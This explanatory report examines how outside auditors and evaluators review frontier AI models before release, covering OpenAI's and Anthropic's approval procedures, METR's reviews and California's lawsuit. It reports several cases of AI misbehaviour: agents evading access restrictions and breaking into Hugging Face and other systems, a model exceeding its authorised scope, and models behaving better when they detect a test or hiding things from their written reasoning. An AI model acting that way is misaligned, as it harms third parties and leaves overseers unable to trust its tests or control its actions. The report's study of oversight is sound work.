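# The role of independent auditors in approving frontier AI models for release

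## What an outside reviewer can do before a model is released

Before a frontier AI model is released, people who do not work for its developer can test the model, read the developer's evidence that it is safe, or check whether the developer follows its own safety rules. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and it also decides whether to release it. Release means letting anyone outside the company use the model, whether a few selected customers or the general public.

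Outside reviewers include evaluators, who test a model or examine the evidence about it, and auditors, who check a developer's claims, controls or conduct against a stated standard. Everyday usage is looser. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), for example, describes evaluators as people who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them. According to the Finnish foreign ministry, nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluation. However, there is no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026). An auditor also may or may not have the power to stop a release.

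### The stages of review

Reviewers can examine a model during training, during internal use, during a limited release and after public release.

During training, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. A reviewer can test a checkpoint for dangerous abilities or study the training process. Outsiders have seldom had this access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that researchers from the evaluator Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs.

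Next, the developer's staff use the model internally for code and research, often as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. A reviewer can ask what the agents have permission to do and who monitors them. Company procedures do not always cover internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk process to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

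In a limited release, selected customers get the model first. The developer can watch how they use it and withdraw access if something goes wrong, and a reviewer can compare test results with actual use. After public release, anyone can test the product, but only in the form the developer sells. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a review's accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it, and users change their habits.

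Most outside review has taken place just before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators have typically tested checkpoints through an API, an interface for sending a model requests and receiving its answers. Testing this late cannot prevent harm that happens before release, a risk described in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) by the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Once a trained model exists, someone can steal it, or employees can misuse it in secret. The model itself may also pursue goals that nobody intended, during training or while it works inside the company.

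A review held just before release comes too late to prevent incidents during internal testing. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during such testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

METR considers testing before release probably necessary, since it can prevent many harms by outside users, such as cybercrime through the API. But METR objects to treating an unreleased model as harmless. A developer can cut off customers or stop its own staff from using a model, but the risk of theft remains for as long as it keeps the trained model.

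### Four kinds of authority

A reviewer's power over a release can take four forms.

- Advice is a recommendation to the developer, which may follow it, ignore it or keep it private.
- A finding is a reviewer's reported conclusion. By itself it neither permits nor forbids a release.
- A sign-off is a reviewer's formal statement that the model or the company meets a stated requirement. It is binding if release may not proceed without it.
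- Clearance is permission to release, given by a body with the power to refuse.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator tests a new model's safeguards by sending 200 requests, each worded to trick the model into writing code for breaking into a hospital network. Six succeed, a rate of 3%, which exceeds the 1% limit in the developer's safety policy.

If the evaluator only advises, she writes to the company's safety team and recommends a fix before launch. The team may agree, or it may decide that the launch date matters more, and the company does not have to tell anyone outside about the six requests.

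If the reviewer reports a finding, she records the six successes, how she obtained them and what access she had. The developer can still launch the model the next morning, but if she is free to publish her report, customers and regulators can ask the company why it went ahead.

Suppose the policy also requires an outside reviewer to confirm that the safeguard meets the 1% limit, and she refuses to sign. If a law requires her signature for release, the developer must repair the safeguard and she must test it again before the launch. If only the company's own policy requires it, the company can rewrite the policy. In both cases, she has judged only whether the safeguard meets a limit someone else set, not whether that limit is sensible or the model is safe overall.

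With clearance, the evaluator supplies only her finding, and a body such as a government agency decides whether to permit the release. The agency might refuse, restrict the model to selected customers, or allow full release despite the 3%, perhaps because the same code is easy to find elsewhere.

Outside reviewers' findings often have no documented effect on decisions. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. Governments took up 40 of 211 adverse findings in some documented way, and only one case involved binding action.

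Those figures include a response only if the company documented it publicly and credited the finding, so a quiet fix would not appear. Such fixes do happen. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which the British and American government AI institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. A reviewer with no power to require changes can still prompt them, but the developer decides whether to make them.

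### What makes a reviewer independent

Reviewers can be more or less independent of the developer's influence. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes first-party evaluation by the developer's own staff, second-party evaluation under contract, and third-party evaluation by independent researchers. By these definitions, much of what the industry calls third-party testing is second-party. Researchers with no contract have the fewest conflicts of interest, but they usually see only what the public sees and generally have to sign an agreement to see more. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, and that this can create a conflict of interest.

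Five questions help to place a reviewer on this scale.

A developer that freely chooses its reviewer can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to make this harder.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out any payment that depends on the findings. Even under that rule, a reviewer may expect to lose the next contract, or its access, if its report is harsh. Other professions limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could easily stay below such a limit, because there are so few frontier developers to work for.

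The AI Evaluator Forum would exclude evaluation organisations that a frontier company owns or governs, or that do other significant business with one. Personal investments matter too. Many people with the right expertise hold shares in AI companies, and banning them all could leave too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the lead auditor holds no direct stake in the audited company and everyone else on the team discloses any they hold.

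Reviewers need freedom to choose their methods and to widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected. In the invented case, the developer could have limited the scope by asking for tests in English only or leaving out the hospital scenario, and the evaluator's report would then have been accurate but of little use.

Developers have legitimate secrets, and a report on a security weakness can help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information before publication, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers whether the missing parts affect the conclusions. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, is sceptical of such arrangements. She told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

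### Three kinds of responsibility

When a released model causes harm, people ask who was responsible, and the question can mean three separate things.

The first meaning is who made the release decision, which is whoever had the power to refuse it. That is the developer where reviewers only advise or report, and also the government where the law requires clearance. A reviewer whose sign-off is binding can hold up a release without making the decision to launch.

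Legal liability for harm depends on local law and the facts of the case. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI, the developer, over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. An outside review does not by itself move liability to the reviewer, but it may affect the case. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help companies show that they took reasonable care, while the standard of care for AI remains unsettled. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, designed so that someone is still liable.

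The reviewer is always responsible for the accuracy of its own report. If several specialist firms share an audit, Brundage and colleagues propose that one lead auditor take responsibility for all of it, from the scope to the conclusions. In the invented case, the evaluator would breach this duty by reporting only two of the six successes. If she reports all six, she has met it, even if the developer launches the model anyway and a hospital is harmed.

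### Why "no problem found" does not mean "safe"

An accurate report can still mislead a reader who takes a clean result as proof of safety. For example, after the developer repairs its safeguard, the safeguard might stop all 300 new requests the evaluator sends, but it could still fail on others.

Let p be the probability that the safeguard fails on a single request, and assume that p is the same each time and that the runs are independent. The probability that n runs in a row are all clean is then (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a long clean record very unlikely, so the evaluator can rule out high values of p. By the usual convention she rules out any value that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

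(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If a reviewer runs 300 tests and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. At a 1% rate, a million real requests of the same kind would produce 10,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 300 runs are too few to show that. They are just enough to support sign-off at a limit of 1%, while a limit of one in a million would require about three million clean runs.

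Medicine has long used the same rule for side effects that do not appear in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives two questions to ask about any report of zero events: how thorough were the detection methods, and how many patients did the researchers follow, and for how long? An AI evaluator also has to decide what counts as a failure, because the estimated number of incidents depends on the definition. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates incidents by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests under three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus failures to refuse, and both plus gibberish.

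Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day. To get more from a small test, they estimated how likely each request was to produce the bad behaviour, even if it had not yet done so, rather than recording only success or failure. They then took the ten riskiest requests, fitted a line showing how the highest risks grow with the number of requests, and extended it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is useful, though about one forecast in seven was further off.

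Both the 3/n rule and this forecasting method assume that test runs resemble real use. Determined attackers make that assumption less reliable because they look for requests the evaluator did not think of. Models that can recognise a test make it less reliable still. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The experiment measured whether models can tell the difference when asked, but not whether they act on it.

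Other work suggests that some models behave better when they think they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert behaviour, and adding reasoning about being in a test led to less. If a model behaves better under test, 3/n is a bound on its failure rate under test but a poor guide to its failure rate in use, and running the same test more times does not make it a better one.

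Researchers disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the AI research nonprofit Transluce, objected that sampling real conversations does not let anyone anticipate new problems.

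## The developer decides: how OpenAI and Anthropic approve a release

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a procedure for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. At both companies, executives make the final decision on advice from their own staff. Outside reviewers may supply evidence or criticism, but neither procedure gives them a vote.

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Both are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It overlaps in places with the *Preparedness Framework*.

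### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. Models at either level must have adequate safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level must also have them during development.

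Approval goes through four steps:

1. OpenAI's staff test the model and judge whether it has reached a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection.
3. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the company's top executives, accepts or rejects the recommendation.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

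Leadership can therefore release a model against the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and within the company only the board can overrule Leadership.

Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold. In early August 2026 OpenAI's preliminary tests could not rule that level out, and the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model's cyber capabilities before deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI began releasing it to selected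 organisations. OpenAI can release a model rated Critical if it has strong enough safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges whether they are strong enough.

Under the framework, OpenAI arranges outside testing only when it thinks a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available. The Safety Advisory Group may also seek independent expert opinions. The test results and opinions become part of the evidence. If an outside tester reported that a safeguard was too weak, the group could recommend a delay, but Leadership could still reject the recommendation.

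OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that much of the text dates from 2023 and that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. In November, the April 2025 version still appeared to be the latest. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards at each stage, from isolated test environments during research to monitoring after release.

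Accounts also differ on who now does the work in step 1. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had split up the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given its work to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told The Next Web that research leaders for the three risk areas all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

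### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC. Its clearest power over releases comes from commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured the business in October 2025. These commitments let the committee order extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

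The power to halt a release is weaker than the power to approve it, because the release can go ahead unless the committee steps in. The committee therefore depends on hearing about a problem in time to act.

The committee is also part of OpenAI. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board. He is not a member of the business's board but may attend its meetings as an observer. This gives him some distance from the executives, though less than an outside reviewer would have. When a reporter asked him in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, Kolter declined to answer.

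### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic's policy centres on risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. It publishes one every three to six months rather than for each release. If it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model.

The company approves a risk report as follows:

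1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff criticise the draft. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.
4. They then send the report and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

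If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models, the last step requires both the board and the Trust to approve the report. This is the main point at which the policy lets anyone block the chief executive, though the decision stays within Anthropic's own governance.

Anthropic must obtain outside review of a report only if the report both covers a "highly capable" model and leaves so much out of its public version that readers cannot judge the conclusions for themselves. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time, a power it gained in April 2026.

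A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and the doubling plausibly comes from automated research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, which together make a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

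Anthropic decides whether a model has met this definition, and therefore whether the company must submit to review. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who follows the company closely, disputed its judgement that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, did not meet the definition. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, stated that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If that part is the threshold for automated research, outside review is now compulsory for any heavily redacted report that covers the model.

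Under the policy, these reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff, and they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. The Trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Reviewers see the report with almost nothing removed, and they may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. They also comment on whether the redactions were reasonable.

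An outside reviewer's comments can arrive after the decision to release a model. Suppose the chief executive approves a report on 1 March and sends it to the board that day. Anthropic has until 8 March to give it to the reviewer, who then has 30 days to comment, until 7 April. A model released on 2 March would by then have been in use for five weeks. Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board sees the report, and may require this later.

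About once a year, Anthropic also pays an outside firm to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were sound.

In practice, Anthropic allows more outside testing than its policy requires. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Their results were advisory under the policy.

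In the same document, Anthropic argues that the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. It recommends this system for the whole industry but does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope of what it was authorised to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal). An agent with this fault, asked to repair one program, might also change the settings on a server that nobody had asked it to touch.

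The reports attribute the decision to OpenAI as a company. Under the Preparedness Framework, Leadership was responsible for making it, although the Safety and Security Committee could also have ordered a delay. Any outside evaluators who had seen the model could have recommended one, but the framework gave them no power to impose it.

The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back a commercial product because of its own tests, but weaker evidence that the written procedure works. The High and Critical thresholds measure dangerous abilities, but the reported fault was in how the model behaved. OpenAI had also just been through a summer of public incidents, and a company under less scrutiny might have weighed the same results differently.

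OpenAI had already slowed its own work in August, when it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

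### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Seven months before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop in comparable circumstances. The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

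The commitment was never absolute. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, covered the case where a model needed stronger safeguards before they were ready. The company promised to act quickly in that case to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February. It mainly argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that Anthropic also complained of slow government action on AI safety.

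Anthropic retains two firm commitments to delay, both for highly capable models. If it has such a model or will soon have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second commitment applies if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, in which case Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

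Critics objected to Anthropic breaking its promise as much as to the new rule. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited it with announcing the change in advance, but argued that people had relied on the old commitments and that dropping them made future cooperation between companies and governments harder. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made those commitments, defended the rewrite. He considers the earlier strategy of making specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals.

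Karnofsky's view has some merit, since a rigid promise can commit a company to measures that later prove pointless. But a safety promise matters most when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic's board could vote to remove this one after consulting the Trust. Mowshowitz concluded in a companion post that the policy's central principle is trust, because the company can change the policy at any time. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also depends on trust, because the company can reverse it when it judges that the model is ready.

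### California's suit against OpenAI

A company that approves its own models may later have to defend its conduct in court. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The suit also lists 100 "Does", placeholders that let the state add other parties later.

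The state's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any social value in unsafe testing.

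The complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Bonta called the July attack one of 80 known incidents. That figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It refers to losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

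According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the July attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and tighter controls on agents.

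OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

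California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as a single violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than a fine of that size, though a court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum.

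This suit concerns development and testing, while other state suits against developers concern harm from released products. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging that the chatbot hurts children and gives adults dangerous medical advice.

### Internal audit

Better checks inside the company might catch such problems earlier. An internal audit team examines a company's controls and reports directly to the board, so the managers it checks cannot simply suppress its findings. Such teams are standard in listed companies and banks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) argues that frontier developers should consider internal audit too, because outside testing mostly covers individual models rather than the organisation around them.

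Internal auditors could check three things:

- the model, including whether its safety tests reflect real behaviour;
- the surrounding systems, such as access controls, monitoring and the protection of unreleased models;
- the company's decisions, including whether anyone can bypass a release check.

A team auditing OpenAI's release decisions, for example, could compare the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation for each of the last ten launches with what Leadership did. If the group had asked for a stronger safeguard, the auditors could look for evidence that it was in place on launch day. An outside evaluator with access only to the model could not do this. Internal auditors could also examine test environments before an incident.

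Timing is still a difficulty. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company with a yearly audit would release about three models between audits. Checks on the models go out of date fastest because new attacks keep appearing. Checks on who can make or override a decision last longer because companies change those arrangements less often.

The main limit of internal auditors is that they work for the company, which makes them less independent. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving business still run by its founders. Hiring an outside firm for the whole audit would make it more independent, but would also expose more of the company's secrets. A compromise is to employ a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists and controls what each may see.

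Even then, the report goes to the board. If Leadership had ignored a warning, the directors would find out and could act, but customers and regulators would usually hear nothing unless the company told them. An outside reviewer with the right to publish can tell customers and regulators directly.

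## Findings without authority: METR's reviews of developers

METR publishes its opinion of developers' safety evidence but has no power to delay a release. A developer invites METR in, the two agree on what METR's staff may see and publish, and the developer alone decides what to do about the findings. METR needs developers' cooperation more than their fees, because only they can give it unreleased models, internal test results and interviews with staff. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit, reported funding commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, and it charged OpenAI nothing for an investigation that month.

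### What Anthropic showed METR

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was practice for requirements that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, was very low but not negligible for two models already in use, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

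METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes METR's access. On 20 August 2025 Anthropic sent a small METR team its draft risk report, including the passages it planned to redact. It also shared a critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, samples of test data, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a capability threshold. METR could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and ask the evaluator Apollo Research what it had seen when testing an early version of the model.

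METR asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. These included that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability, and that Anthropic had told METR everything a researcher would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, since they would not know which version of events to repeat. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistency between that person's account and the checklist. One interview is a weak check, and METR had no direct way to verify some of the other information, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

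Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. METR's informal understanding was that the company would check for leaked secrets and not alter the conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it asked more than two dozen questions and read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gave the public an outside opinion on passages it could not read. METR accepted all five redactions, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. It also suggested a more accurate label for a redaction that Anthropic had attributed to public safety alone.

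Reviewers' access did not grow steadily from one review to the next. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it entirely, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept their conclusions. The veto is still a serious weakness in such an arrangement, because outsiders might never have learned that the review existed if Anthropic had used it.

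METR's November review had better terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. By then a METR team also had employee-level access inside Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

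### Agreement with the conclusion but not the evidence

In its 2025 and March 2026 reviews, METR graded each problem it found as minor, significant or critical. A significant problem created real uncertainty about a claim, and a critical one put the report's main conclusion in doubt. METR found no critical problems in either review.

In 2025 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its main objection was that Anthropic was too confident in what it could learn from reading a model's written reasoning and from tests that the model might recognise as tests. METR thought these models were too limited for the mistake to matter much.

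METR took a similar view of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had analysed eight ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe, and METR agreed with its assessment of five and mostly agreed on the other three. It was less satisfied with the general claims behind these assessments. Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests, but METR marked its view of that claim as "uncertain". It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of employees.

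METR made a stronger criticism in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic's staff survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

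METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore be accurate but would omit the more useful finding that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

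The November review came closer to disagreeing with Anthropic on a point that matters under the company's policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but adds that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. One warning sign in the policy is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a longer METR study published alongside the review estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

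An estimate centred on the threshold with so wide a range supports "plausibly" but not much more. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thought on her own reading of the study that the threshold had already been crossed. Readers outside Anthropic cannot easily settle the question because the company redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR. Mowshowitz particularly regretted the redaction of the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop progress from speeding up further.

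Two weeks after the review, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. If METR's finding prompted that step, it would be the review's most important effect so far, but the timing alone is weak evidence that it did.

### What Anthropic changed

There is better evidence that METR's questions changed Anthropic's reports. In 2025 METR asked how much pressure training had put on the reasoning that Opus 4 writes out before it answers. If developers penalise a model for what appears in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave such things out, and the reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report.

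An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The process was less tidy than the drop from 23 to 12 makes it look, because some issues on the final list were new and Anthropic had dealt with others in conversation. But METR confirmed that the published risk report addressed many of its objections. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also published some information about how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from each other and from an earlier model, without releasing the redacted figures.

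Other exchanges do not appear in Anthropic's report, so the public has to rely on METR's summary of them. During the Opus 4.6 review, private answers from Anthropic led METR to drop one objection and downgrade another from significant to minor. Anthropic also told METR that one of its own experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

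In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this set included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

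Anthropic's own staff found the gap when the company had to put its records in order for an outside reviewer, so METR did not need any authority to bring this about.

### Reviews after release

METR reviewed the risk reports on Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.6 after Anthropic had released those models, so its reviews could not have influenced the decisions to launch them.

METR (2026) wrote in March that it would have been less confident in its conclusion about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before the launch would not have had that evidence and would have had to ask for better tests or accept more uncertainty. The developer would have had to decide whether to wait.

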